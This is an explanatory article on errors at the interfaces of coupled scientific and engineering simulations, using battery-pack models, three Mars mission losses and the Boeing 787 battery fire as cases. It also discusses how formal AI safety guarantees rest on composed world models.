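# Errors at the interfaces of coupled scientific models and the limits of verified guarantees

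## Coupled models and the guarantees that rest on them

A coupled model is a set of separate mathematical models that run together and pass results to one another. Each covers one part of a system or one kind of physics within it. Engineers use coupled models to predict how batteries, aircraft and power grids will behave, often before they are built. Some researchers now want to base safety guarantees for AI systems on the same sort of model. A computer would prove that an AI system stays within set limits, and the proof would assume a mathematical model of the surrounding world. Both uses depend heavily on the interfaces between models. A team can check its own model carefully and still not know much about how it will behave when another team's model supplies its inputs.

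### Why engineers join models

In *Co-simulation*, a survey of the field, Gomes, Thule and colleagues (2017) judge it impractical in general to replace coupled models with equations written in one language and solved by one solver, the program that works out the solution step by step. Each branch of engineering has its own simulation peculiarities, they argue, and no single language and algorithm suits them all. Differences in time scale are a large part of the problem. The switches in a car's power electronics open and close thousands of times a second, while the battery takes minutes to warm up. A solver taking steps short enough for the switches would compute the battery's temperature far more often than necessary.

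Organisation matters at least as much as mathematics. In the 2018 version of *Co-simulation*, Gomes, Thule and colleagues describe products whose parts come from different teams and outside suppliers, each working in parallel with its own tools. The later the partial designs are combined, the worse the result tends to be. Firms also have old models they want to keep using. An existing model of an electric motor may be a detailed finite-element model, a magnetic circuit or a few simple equations. *Interoperability of Electric Drive Models using HELICS* (2026) presents a framework for running such models together, whatever language they are written in.

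Trade secrets also make it harder to guarantee that a coupled simulation is correct. Gil, Baş and colleagues (2025), in *FMI-Based Distributed Co-Simulation with Enhanced Security and Intellectual Property Safeguards*, built a tool that keeps each model on its owner's machine and sends only inputs and outputs over the network. They tried it on three coupled models of a test bench for 16-megawatt wind turbines: the bench's controller, its motor, and the generator under test. Fifty seconds of simulated time took about 3 seconds to compute over a wired local network and 79 to 94 seconds through a public server, with the same simulation results each time. But whoever joins the models cannot look inside them, and Gomes and colleagues conclude that suppliers have to reveal something about the contents before anyone can ensure that the joined simulation is correct. How much they should reveal is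 a separate research question.

### Units, exchanges and steps

A simulation unit is one model together with its own solver, run as a part of a larger simulation. In the usual notation, unit $i$ has an internal state $x_i$ (temperatures, say, or concentrations), receives inputs $u_i$ and produces outputs $y_i$:

$$\dot{x}_i = f_i(x_i, u_i), \qquad y_i = g_i(x_i, u_i).$$

Joining two units means adding equations such as $u_1 = y_2$ and $u_2 = y_1$. The quantities in these equations are the interface variables, for example force, temperature, current or heat flow.

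There are two ways to solve a coupled system. A monolithic simulation solves all the equations in one solver, including those that connect the units. The battery toolbox described in *BattMo* (2025) does this for chemistry and heat. A co-simulation gives each unit its own solver, and the units exchange data only at set times $0, H, 2H$ and so on. The interval $H$ is the exchange step, which the literature calls the macro step or communication step. Between exchanges, each unit takes smaller internal steps and has to guess its inputs. The simplest guess is that they haven't changed since the last exchange. If $H$ is one second and a thermal unit takes internal steps of a tenth of a second, it takes ten steps with the same heat figure, which is a second old by the end of the last step.

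Much of industry joins models through the Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), a standard for packaging a model as a unit that other software can run. More than 230 tools support it, according to the Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification*. A supplier can ship the equations alone, for the customer's solver to handle, or ship equations and solver together for co-simulation. *Automatic integration of SystemC in the FMI standard for Software-defined Vehicle design* (2025) reports that the car industry most often chooses co-simulation, because a vehicle involves so many kinds of engineering. The specification warns that co-simulation delays information passing through a unit. It also doesn't define the co-simulation algorithm, the program that controls when units exchange data and what happens between exchanges. Two firms could therefore connect identical units in full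 compliance with the standard and get different results.

That difference is an example of coupling error, which comes from how units are joined and is separate from the errors inside each unit. Experience with coupling error at scale was limited when Gomes and colleagues did their survey. They counted at least 48 reported industrial applications between 2011 and 2016, most of which coupled only two simulators.

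### The running example: a battery pack

Simulating an electric vehicle's battery pack requires at least four models, covering the chemistry inside the cells, the flow of heat, the mechanics of the cells and case, and the electric circuit. The circuit sets the current, the current drives the reactions, the reactions release heat, and the heat speeds up the reactions. Normally the cooling system removes heat as fast as the cells produce it. *Regime-Aware Physics-Guided Early Warning of Lithium-Ion Battery Thermal Runaway Using Thermo-Mechanical Signals* (2026) defines thermal runaway as beginning when the cells generate more heat than the pack can shed.

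For common lithium-ion cells with nickel-rich cathodes, Li, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Safety Frontiers in Electrochemical Energy Storage*, put the onset of thermal runaway at about 90 °C, the point of no return near 205 °C and the peak at roughly 700 to 800 °C. Gas builds up as the cell heats, and the cell may vent or burst. Wiring cells in parallel can help the failure spread, because the electrical and thermal effects reinforce each other. Even within one cell, much of the danger comes from interactions between its parts. Li and colleagues report measurements on a nickel-rich cell in which about 59% of the oxygen released at the cathode crossed over and reacted at the anode, producing 65% of all the heat. A model of the cathode alone, however well tested, would omit most of that heat.

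The mechanical side is less dramatic and shows the coupling more clearly. Electrode particles swell as they take up lithium, and they push on the binder around them and eventually on the case. Giudici, Galvis and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating multiscale mechanics in lithium-ion battery models*, trace how that pressure acts back on the chemistry. In their model the rate $N$ at which lithium leaves a particle's surface is

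$$N = K J \sinh\!\left(\frac{F\eta}{2RT}\right), \qquad \eta = \phi_s - \phi_e - U(c) - \frac{V_c}{3F}\,\sigma.$$

Here $K$ is a rate constant, $J$ is a factor that depends on the concentrations, and $F$ and $R$ are physical constants. The electrical model provides the electric potentials $\phi_s$ (in the particle) and $\phi_e$ (in the electrolyte). The chemical model provides the lithium concentration $c$, which fixes the equilibrium voltage $U$. A thermal model would provide the temperature $T$, which also determines $K$; in real cells, $K$ rises steeply with temperature. The mechanical model provides the stress $\sigma$, the sum of the three normal stresses at the surface. $V_c$ is the volume that a mole of lithium adds. Compression makes $\sigma$ negative, which raises $\eta$ and drives lithium out of the particle. The two equations therefore depend on four models, and an error in any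 of them changes the current.

Giudici and colleagues find that the mechanical effects shift the cell's potential by several millivolts at full charge, which is small compared with a cell voltage of nearly four volts. They also cite experiments in which an external pressure of about one atmosphere changed capacity and resistance. Whether a pack model should include these effects depends on what the model is for.

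Many interface variables come in pairs whose product is power. Engineers who draw systems as networks of energy flows call one member of the pair the effort and the other the flow: *Multiport Systems and Bond Graphs* (2017) lists force and velocity, torque and angular velocity, pressure and volume flow rate, voltage and current. Hogan (1994), in *Summary of Basic Bond Graph Elements*, writes the rule as $P = ef$. In the battery pack the pairs look like this:

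| Interface | What crosses it | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit and cell | voltage, current | power |
| Swelling cell and case | force, velocity of the cell wall | power |
| Gas and vent | pressure, volume flow rate | power |
| Electrolyte and electrode particle | chemical potential, molar flow of lithium | power |
| Cell and cooling system | temperature, heat flow | not power |

Heat is the exception because a heat flow is already a power, in watts, so multiplying it by a temperature gives nothing useful. Where the product of the two variables is a power, the modeller can check without extra work that the watts leaving one unit equal the watts entering the next.

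### Three meanings of "verified"

Suppose $r(t)$ is what the real pack does, $x(t)$ the exact solution of the model's equations, and $\tilde{x}(t)$ what the computer produces. Then

$$|r - \tilde{x}| \;\le\; |r - x| + |x - \tilde{x}|.$$

Numerical verification deals with the last term by checking that the program solves its equations accurately, whether or not they are the right equations. Validation deals with the term before it by comparing the model with measurements for a stated use. Gomes and colleagues call accuracy a property of the simulator and validity a property of the model, and either can be present without the other. In practice the two are hard to separate because $x$ itself is unknown for most models. A test bench compares $r$ with $\tilde{x}$, so a model can pass because the solver's error cancels enough of the modelling error.

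The stated use matters because a model's assumptions hold only under certain conditions. Gomes and colleagues use the term "experimental frame" for the set of assumptions under which a comparison between model and reality is fair. Their example is Hooke's law, which predicts a spring's force only for small deformations. The battery model of Giudici and colleagues also has a frame. It treats the binder as a simple elastic solid, follows a single cycle, and ignores pressure in the liquid electrolyte. They consider ignoring this pressure reasonable at slow charging rates but possibly wrong when something strikes the cell. If someone connected the model to a crash simulation, where its makers advise caution, no error message would appear.

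Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model satisfies a written specification. The proof covers every behaviour that the model allows, not just the runs that somebody tested. Engineers use the word differently. When they call a battery simulation verified, they usually mean that its numerical results solve the model's equations. Neither kind of verification compares the model with measurements of a real battery.

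### What a formal guarantee states

Every formal guarantee about a physical system has the form "system $S$ satisfies specification $P$ relative to model $M$". For the pack, $S$ might be the charging controller, $P$ the requirement that no cell exceeds 60 °C, and $M$ the coupled model of chemistry, heat, mechanics and circuit. If $M$ omits a path by which heat travels from cell to cell, the theorem is still true, but it applies to a modelled pack that is safer than the one in the car.

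Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose basing AI safety on guarantees of this form. Their design has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof, or at least a sound bound on the probability of failure, that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence, because testers can miss failures and conditions change after release. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build good enough world models.

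They define a world model $m$ as a function that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI system then observes. Returning a set lets the modeller represent ignorance. If nobody knows how a person will respond, the model can allow a range of responses, and the verifier must cover them all. A specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy $\pi$ (the AI system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates $\psi(\pi, m)$, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. None of these functions takes the real world as an argument, so only a separate requirement connects them to it: the world model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of too many possibilities.

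That would be hard for a single model to do, and Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect one to. Their sketch for a self-driving car combines models of the car's other components, surrounding traffic, the road and weather, and the people involved. Their most ambitious option is a world model formally verified as a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Because such a model would require an immense amount of computation, they suggest that "approximate world models can be combined as compositional modules of one another", much as science treats a fluid as molecules, molecules as atoms, and atoms as elementary particles.

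Composing models is harder than the analogy suggests. In the fluid case, the coarse model summarises the fine one, and information passes mostly from fine to coarse. In a battery pack, the models of chemistry, heat and circuit sit side by side, and each continually changes the others' inputs. Even models at different scales can affect each other in both directions. In the work of Giudici and colleagues, the swelling of particles deforms the whole cell, and clamping the cell changes the chemistry in each particle.

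What the proposal needs is a property that Gomes and colleagues call compositionality. If every unit satisfies some property, the whole should satisfy it as well. They trace most of the challenges in co-simulation to it, and in 2018 they described ensuring it, for a given set of properties, as an open research question. One approach gives each component a contract, a statement of what it assumes of its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Any approach has to deal with the ways in which a composed model can go wrong:

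- Error inside a part. The cell model has a wrong rate constant, or its solver takes steps that are too long. The error would be there if the model ran alone.
- A wrong or missing connection. Two units use opposite signs for the same current, or the pack model has no route by which oxygen from the cathode reaches the anode.
- Timing. The thermal unit works from a heat figure that the chemistry has already left behind.
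- False energy. The watts leaving one unit differ from the watts entering the next, often because the two sides multiply values from different moments, and the simulation gains or loses energy that no physical process accounts for.
- Splitting. A program advances the chemistry with the temperature frozen, then the temperature with the chemistry frozen, and takes the result for a joint solution. This can happen inside one program, with no separate units at all.
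- Evidence or proof that does not carry over. Bench tests of a free-standing cell leave open how it behaves when clamped between hot neighbours, and a theorem about the charging controller may assume a range of coolant temperatures that the cooling model does not respect.

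## Wrong and missing connections between models

Some coupling errors shrink when the units exchange data more often. Others keep their size however short the exchange step is, because the mistake lies in the connecting equations themselves. Suppose the thermal unit of a battery pack follows

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = P - h\,(T - T_c),$$

where $C$ is the pack's heat capacity, $P$ the heat its cells produce, $T_c$ the coolant temperature and $h$ the heat the coolant removes per degree of difference. The pack settles at $T_c + P/h$. If the pack has eight cells and the cell model sends the heat of one cell where the thermal unit expects the heat of all eight, the temperature rise comes out at an eighth of its proper value. Cutting the exchange step from a second to a millisecond only gives the wrong answer more precisely. Leaving the connection out altogether is the extreme case, in which the thermal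 unit gets no heat at all.

### Quantities that change meaning on the way

Wrong units of measurement are the best-known mistake of this kind and probably the easiest to guard against. Wrong signs are harder to notice. A battery cell's heat has a large part that grows with the square of the current and a smaller part that is proportional to the current and can warm or cool the cell. If the circuit model counts discharge as positive and the heat model counts it as negative, the heat model calculates the large part correctly but gives the smaller part the wrong sign. An engineer comparing the result with measurements might never notice the error at high currents, where the large part dominates.

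Two models can also use the same unit and sign for a quantity but define it differently. A cell model may output swelling along the cell's own thickness, while the case model treats the value as swelling along the length of the pack. Averages are especially risky because they can hide an extreme value. If one cell of eight is at 130 °C and the other seven are at 30 °C, the mean is 42.5 °C. A charging controller with a 60 °C limit intended for the hottest cell would keep charging if it received the mean.

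A number can also be correct in all these respects and still fall outside the range where the receiving model is valid.

### Three losses at Mars

The Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA weather satellite, disappeared on 23 September 1999, minutes after firing its main engine to enter orbit. During the cruise from Earth, sunlight pressing on its solar panel had spun up the flywheels that held it steady, and small thrusters fired periodically to let the wheels slow down. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft off its path. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file, which the navigators' software used to compute the trajectory. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification called for newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-force seconds. A pound of force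 is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software underestimated each impulse by that factor.

Each error was small. At the orbiter's launch mass of 629 kg, an impulse of 10 pound-force seconds changes the velocity by about 7 centimetres per second, and the navigation software would have computed 1.6. But the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, because the solar panel stuck out on one side and the engineers had dropped a planned daily flip that would have cancelled the effect of this asymmetry. They had not told the navigation team. The navigators aimed to pass 226 km above the surface, but the orbiter came in at about 57 km, below the minimum survivable altitude of 80 km.

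In this case, one part plainly failed its own requirement. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) adds that neither the programmers nor the testers made proper use of the interface specification. The orbiter's onboard software did the same calculation correctly in metric units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch. Format errors kept the ground files out of use for four months, but within a week of first using them, in April 1999, the team could see that something was wrong. Radio tracking could not settle the matter, because Doppler shift measures motion along the line of sight and the thrusters pushed mostly across it. The NASA board also found that nobody appeared to have tested the ground software end to end.

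Ten weeks later NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander. According to *Entry, Descent And Landing*, the lander was meant to switch off its radar about 40 metres up and cut its engines when sensors in the footpads detected touchdown. The same sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs sprang open, while the lander still hung from its parachute. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* explains that the software would record such a signal as touchdown if it lasted for two readings. It would then have used that stored result to cut the engines as soon as it began using the sensors, near 40 metres. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions* puts the resulting impact at about 50 miles per hour.

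Nobody has confirmed this account, because the lander sent no data during its descent. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a board that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory appointed, calls early engine shutdown the probable cause. The board had little doubt about this but could not rule out other failures.

If the account is right, the lander's parts came much closer to meeting their requirements than the orbiter's did. Engineers knew that the sensors would give a false signal. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, reports that the flight software was supposed to ignore it, but the requirement was not specific. The testimony in SpaceNews' *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* goes further, stating that no software requirement called for clearing spurious signals before using the sensors. A program could satisfy its written specification and still crash the lander. According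 to NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001), the test plans also did not call for a check of immunity to brief signals, and the engineers did not repeat the full leg-deployment test after correcting the wiring.

The third case involves a value outside its range. Schiaparelli, a European test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016. The European Space Agency's inquiry, which reported in May 2017, traced the crash to the moment the parachute opened. The lander swung faster than the designers' parachute model had predicted, and its rotation sensor saturated, meaning that it reached the highest rate it could register. While the sensor signalled saturation, the guidance software treated the lander as turning steadily at that maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The software added up this false rate and calculated an orientation that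 was wrong by about 165 degrees, which is nearly upside down.

Some time later the radar began measuring the distance to the ground. To turn a slanted distance $r$ into an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the estimated tilt:

$$h = r\cos\theta, \qquad \cos 165^\circ \approx -0.97.$$

A distance of 4 km therefore became an altitude of about −3.9 km. The software did not check whether the altitude was plausible. Because the computed altitude was below the landing threshold, the software released the parachute, fired the thrusters for about three seconds and switched them off. The lander then fell from roughly 3.7 km.

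Schiaparelli's parachute opened and its radar measured distance correctly. The rotation sensor signaled saturation, but for longer than the 15 milliseconds the designers had expected. Nobody had recorded the real figure when accepting the hardware, so it is hard to say what it would mean for the sensor to have met its requirements. The inquiry put more weight on the parachute model, for which the team had allowed too little uncertainty. Investigators made the same criticism of models behind the 2001 loss of NASA's X-43A, a hypersonic test aircraft. With a shorter time step, Schiaparelli would still have computed the wrong angle.

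### The Boeing 787 battery fire

In the Mars case, the models were connected, but the connections carried the wrong information. The safety analysis of the Boeing 787's battery omitted the connection through which one failing cell sets off its neighbours.

On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston after a flight from Tokyo. A mechanic found heavy smoke and two small flames at a battery in an equipment bay below. The passengers had already left, but one firefighter suffered minor injuries. The battery supplied power to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. It weighed 28 kg and held eight lithium-ion cells in two rows of four. Nine days later, a battery of the same model failed aboard another 787 over Japan. The pilots made an emergency landing, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded American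 787s.

Boeing hired Thales to design the power conversion system. Thales hired GS Yuasa for the battery and another firm for the charger, and GS Yuasa hired a fourth company for the monitoring electronics. Boeing remained responsible for the whole design. Its safety assessment identified overcharging as the only known way for a battery to vent smoke and fire, and required protection that would limit the chance of an overcharge to one in a billion flight hours. The assessment also assumed that an internal short circuit would make only one cell vent, without fire. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) points out that the assessment depended on this assumption without stating it.

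There was little evidence that a failing cell would not set off its neighbours. In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged battery to cause an internal short. The cell smoked and its neighbours warmed up, but none of them vented. The company used a pre-production battery with a different vent arrangement and did the test at the temperature of the equipment bay in flight, well below the battery's 70 °C operating limit. It also left the battery case ungrounded, whereas on the aircraft a wire connects the case to the airframe. In 2009 a cell vented by accident during a test of the electrical system and again did not set off its neighbours, but that test was not designed to study whether a failure would spread. The formal qualification tests shorted, overcharged and drained whole batteries from outside. None of these tests drove a cell into thermal runaway,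 so they gave no evidence about how a runaway would affect neighbouring cells.

A warning also came in the same month as the nail test, when a development battery went into thermal runaway and started a fire at the charger company's building. The suspected cause was an internal short followed by overcharging of at least one other cell. GS Yuasa and Thales responded by adding a circuit to interrupt charging.

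After the Boston fire, the NTSB had the testing firm UL repeat the nail test under other conditions, and Japan's safety board ran three tests of its own. The NTSB report gives all the results:

| Test | Case grounded | Starting temperature | Runaway spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | no | about 10–15 °C | no |
| UL | yes | 11–14 °C | no |
| UL | no | 70 °C | yes, to all cells |
| Japan's safety board | no | 30 °C | no |
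| Japan's safety board | yes | 30 °C | yes |
| Japan's safety board | yes | 70 °C | yes |

One trial per condition is too few to separate the effects of heat and grounding reliably, but both seem to matter, and the 2006 test had neither. Even in UL's cool test, where the runaway did not spread, the other cells discharged uncontrollably through the ground wire until it melted. GS Yuasa's bench had no such electrical path between the cells and the airframe.

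The NTSB reconstructed much of how the Boston failure spread. Each cell contains three windings, rolled-up layers of electrode, which share the same terminals. When one winding shorts, the other two push current into it, and the heat soon ruins them as well. In a UL test, a cell reached about 65 °C five seconds after the short, 260 °C after 27 seconds and a peak of about 320 °C after a minute and a half. The Boston failure began in cell 5 or cell 6. The burn pattern points to cell 6 and the recorded voltage to cell 5, and investigators never settled which. From there the failure spread along the row. Cells 6, 7 and 8 vented in that order. On the other side, cells 1 to 3 vented with less force. The vent on cell 4 stayed closed, but heat melted the cell's seals and it lost electrolyte.

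Bad parts don't fully explain this case, because the specification contained no requirement for how the battery should behave with one cell in runaway. GS Yuasa had put spacing and insulation between the cells, but no one had tied these features to a measurable target or tested them against one. Inspections by GS Yuasa and Boeing had found that the battery complied with its specification. The NTSB did find some departures, including riveted joints without the compression that Boeing required, and manufacturing methods that could leave wrinkles and debris inside cells.

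The FAA's rules might have exposed the gap, because one of its special conditions for the aircraft required the battery design to prevent "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". But the certification documents did not link that condition to a hazard, an assumption, a requirement and a test. Boeing's authorised reviewers and FAA engineers both examined the safety assessment without noticing that a runaway test was missing.

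The predicted failure rate fared badly as well. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design in service and knew of no failures among them. From this Boeing derived a rate of about one cell venting in 10 million flight hours. When the second battery failed, the fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours, which makes at least one event per 26,000 hours, or nearly 400 times the prediction. If the predicted rate had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. (Counting hours per battery, with two batteries to an aircraft, still leaves a factor of about 190.)

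The statistics alone do not explain such a gap. If 14,000 cells run for a year without failing, one can be 95% confident that a set of eight will fail less than about once in 5 million hours, provided the cells fail independently and do the same work in the same surroundings. The NTSB found no documented analysis comparing industrial and aircraft use. Industrial cells, for example, do not go through the altitude changes that aircraft cells do.

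### What unit and type checks can catch

Automatic unit checking requires a unit label on every number. In dimension checking, a checker can write each unit as a product of powers of base units, such as kg·m/s for impulse and kg·m²/s³ for heat flow, and reject connections between quantities whose powers differ. This would stop someone from connecting a force to an impulse, but it would not have caught the error in the Mars Climate Orbiter's file, because pound-force seconds and newton-seconds have the same powers. To tell them apart, the checker also needs the conversion factor.

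Version 3.0 of the FMI standard has a place for this information. Each simulation unit comes with a file describing its variables, and the supplier can declare for each one whether it is an input or an output, its unit of measurement, its minimum and maximum, and a typical size. The declaration of a unit of measurement can give the powers of the base units together with a factor and an offset:

$$\text{value in base units} = \text{factor}\times\text{value} + \text{offset}.$$

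The factor for pound-force seconds is 4.448 and the offset is zero. The factor for degrees Fahrenheit is 5/9 and the offset is 255.37, but a separate marker identifies temperature differences, for which the offset must be left out. Without that marker, a rise of 10 °F would be converted to a rise of 261 kelvins instead of 5.6. The simulation software could also catch an error like Schiaparelli's negative altitude if it checked values against a declared range. However, suppliers may omit most of these declarations, and their usefulness depends heavily on what the importing software does with them.

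Modelica, a modelling language from the association that maintains FMI, builds more of the physics into the connector. A heat connector carries a temperature and a heat flow, and an electrical connector a voltage and a current. Joining two heat connectors $a$ and $b$ generates the equations

$$T_a = T_b, \qquad \dot{Q}_a + \dot{Q}_b = 0.$$

Every component counts flow into itself as positive, so the second equation gives the two flows opposite signs and makes the heat leaving one side equal the heat entering the other. The compiler rejects a connection between a heat connector and an electrical one. FMI 3.0 has a similar feature called "terminals", which group the variables belonging to one physical connection and can mark some of them as flows.

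All of these checks compare labels, and a label can be wrong. Suppose the orbiter's programmers had declared their output in newton-seconds, as the specification required, but computed the values in pound-force seconds. A checker at the interface would have found matching declarations and missed the error. A checker that followed the units through the program line by line could have caught it, provided it started from a correctly labelled thruster figure. Someone could also have caught it by comparing the file with the figures arriving from the spacecraft.

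A connection can be wrong even when both variables are labelled correctly. The 787's battery had temperature sensors on only two bus bars, the metal strips that join the cells. A modeller could connect a bus bar reading to a monitoring unit's input for cell temperature, since both are temperatures in kelvins and both values may be well within range. But NTSB and UL found that the bus bars were cooler than the cells and that their temperature lagged behind. During simulated engine starts, a rivet on one cell reached 157 °C, hot enough to melt nearby parts of the plastic separator between the electrodes, and the battery's monitoring system did not detect it. A more exact type, such as "highest temperature inside cell 5", would block the connection, but software can enforce that distinction only after someone has thought of it.

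The limit in the monitoring system had a similar flaw. Boeing set the battery's maximum operating temperature at 70 °C, the same as for the nickel-cadmium batteries on its other aircraft. UL found that the lithium-ion cells began heating themselves at about 62 °C. The limit had the right units but came from experience with a different kind of battery.

No checker can object to an equation that nobody wrote. Here is a simple heat model for cell $i$ in a pack:

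$$C\,\frac{dT_i}{dt} = P_i - h\,(T_i - T_c) - \sum_{j} k_{ij}\,(T_i - T_j).$$

The sum at the end is the heat that passes to the other cells, where $k_{ij}$ is the heat flow from cell $i$ to cell $j$ per degree of temperature difference. Without the sum, every remaining term is still in watts, and each unknown temperature still has one equation. The model compiles and runs, and it gives sensible results as long as all the cells stay at about the same temperature, as they do in most ordinary tests.

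When a connection is missing, the tools supply a default value. In Modelica, a connector left open has zero flow, so a cell wall with nothing attached becomes a perfect insulator. In FMI, an unconnected input keeps its starting value. Both rules are convenient, but they let a forgotten connection add a specific physical assumption to the model.

### Looking for connections that nobody drew

To find an omitted connection, engineers have to go through the ones that could exist. They can do this with an interface matrix, a square table that lists every component down the side and again along the top. In each box, they write what the row's component passes to the column's component, or why it passes nothing. For the 787, the eight battery cells, the battery case, the charger, the monitoring unit and the airframe make 12 components. That gives 132 boxes to fill in, or 528 if the engineers ask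 separately about heat, electricity, force and gas. The work is tedious, but it would have required someone to record whether heat could pass from cell 5 to cell 6.

An engineer could still have entered a wrong answer, such as "does not spread, see nail test", and the box would have looked complete. The matrix also has no box for a component missing from the list, and a team that thinks of the battery as a self-contained product may well leave out the airframe.

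System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works backwards from the losses that analysts want to prevent. They draw the system as a set of controllers, commands and feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Then they look for possible causes, including false or missing feedback. For the Mars Polar Lander, the command to shut down the engines is dangerous at any height from which the lander could not survive the fall. Asking what might trigger it early leads to the footpad sensors, and then to anything other than touchdown that could shake the legs. STPA can find such hazards even when every component works properly, which gives it an advantage over methods that start from a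 list of component failures. But the analysis depends on how the analysts draw the system. Heat seeping from one battery cell to the next is neither a command nor feedback, so they would have to think of it as something that disturbs the battery.

Finding the hazard may not be enough either. After losing the orbiter, JPL assembled more than 50 senior specialists to draw up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways the coming landing could fail. They included a premature touchdown signal. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, explained how it had designed and tested the software, and the team was left with no concerns. The software did not behave as intended, which a test with the real sensor signals could have shown but a review of the contractor's description could not.

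Of these methods, only tests of the installed system can reveal a connection no one has thought of, because the hardware includes it whether or not a model does. Testing the parts separately loses this advantage. JPL noted that engineers had tested the lander's backup radio link, which ran through another spacecraft orbiting Mars, only in pieces and never end to end with the flight hardware. For aircraft batteries, the NTSB recommended forcing one cell into runaway in a set-up that replicates the installation, under the conditions that produce the worst outcome. Choosing those conditions still takes judgement. For example, in UL's tests, a grounded battery passed the nail test at 11–14 °C, and an ungrounded one failed it at 70 °C.

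Boeing added insulation between the cells to stop a runaway from spreading, then put the whole battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a duct to the outside of the aircraft, in case it spread anyway. This redesign did not depend on finding every path. For assumptions that would be dangerous if wrong, an industry guideline in use during the 787's certification had already suggested this approach of showing that the design limits the damage when the assumption fails.

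## Errors from exchanging data only at intervals

Even when every connection exists and carries the right quantity, the units use old inputs between exchanges. The resulting errors usually shrink as the exchange step gets shorter, but there are exceptions. In one, shortening the step during a run leaves a larger error than keeping it fixed.

### One exchange step

The orchestrator is the program that runs the units. In its simplest form, it repeats one cycle: set each unit's inputs, tell each unit to advance by $H$, read the outputs, and copy them to the connected inputs. Kyllingstad, Sadjina and Skjong (2025) point out in *Error estimation and step size control with minimal subsystem interfaces* that a unit can take part in a co-simulation if it can accept inputs, advance by $H$ and provide outputs, without revealing anything else.

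Orchestrators differ in which outputs they pass on and when. Suppose a small battery pack has lost its cooling. It has a heat capacity of 1,000 joules per degree, starts at 25 °C, and produces 100 watts of heat plus 2 watts for every degree above 25 °C. One unit computes the heat from the temperature, another computes the temperature from the heat, and they exchange values every 10 seconds. The exact temperature after 20 seconds is 27.041 °C.

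In parallel exchange (Jacobi), both units advance at the same time, using the values from the start of the step. The thermal unit receives 100 watts and reaches 26 °C. The heat unit still uses 25 °C, so it supplies 100 watts again, and the second step ends at 27.00 °C. In sequential exchange (Gauss-Seidel), the thermal unit advances first. The heat unit then receives 26 °C and supplies 102 watts, and the second step ends at 27.02 °C. Sequential exchange halves the error, but the two units can no longer run at the same time.

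In repeated exchange, the orchestrator treats the first result as provisional. It resets both units to the start of the step and runs them again, this time with the heat rising linearly from 100 to 102 watts. The thermal unit now reaches 26.01 °C, which raises the final heat slightly, and after another round or two the values stop changing. Two such steps end at 27.041 °C, correct to the last digit shown. A version that takes less computation stops after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the values agree. Gomes, Thule and colleagues (2018) call this version semi-implicit in *Co-simulation of Continuous Systems*.

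Repeating a step requires rollback, the ability to restore a unit's earlier state exactly, and many industrial units lack it. *Distributed Co-Simulation of Maritime Systems and Operations* (2017) notes that version 2.0 of the FMI standard made rollback optional, and *MISSILES* (2022) reports that it is very seldom possible in practice. According to Kyllingstad and colleagues, the big commercial tools increasingly support rollback, but niche software and handwritten models often don't. The most accurate scheme is therefore often unavailable for the black-box models that co-simulation was meant to accommodate.

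### How the error depends on the step

If the heat flow into the thermal unit rises steadily by $a$ watts per second, holding it at its last value between exchanges misses

$$\int_0^H a s\,ds = \tfrac{1}{2}aH^2$$

joules in each step. A run of length $T$ contains $T/H$ steps, so the total comes to $\tfrac{1}{2}aTH$. With heat rising by 10 watts per second and an exchange step of one second, the thermal unit loses 5 joules per step and 300 joules in a minute. A step of a tenth of a second cuts the loss to 30 joules, at the price of ten times as many exchanges.

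Extending the line through the last two values is more accurate. Once two values are available, a steady rise causes no error, and the error for other signals depends on how fast the slope changes. The error per step shrinks with $H^3$ and the total error with $H^2$, so a step ten times shorter makes the total error a hundred times smaller. Higher-degree polynomials improve the rate further for smooth signals. When a signal suddenly levels off, however, extrapolation continues the old trend for another step and overshoots.

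In their survey, Gomes and colleagues give two conditions under which all three exchange schemes approach the exact solution as $H$ shrinks. Each unit's solver must converge, and it must be possible to write the coupled model as ordinary differential equations for its state. Some connections violate the second condition. For example, if a rigid link forces two masses to share one position, neither unit can output the force in the link directly, so the orchestrator has to search for a force that keeps the positions equal. Shrinking $H$ also has practical limits, because computing time grows and rounding errors begin to matter.

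Holding an input constant between exchanges also makes it jump at each exchange. A solver designed for smooth inputs may respond by repeatedly shortening its internal step, as it would for a steep slope, but shorter steps don't make the jump any smaller. Eventually the solver reaches its minimum step and continues, after wasting a good deal of computing time.

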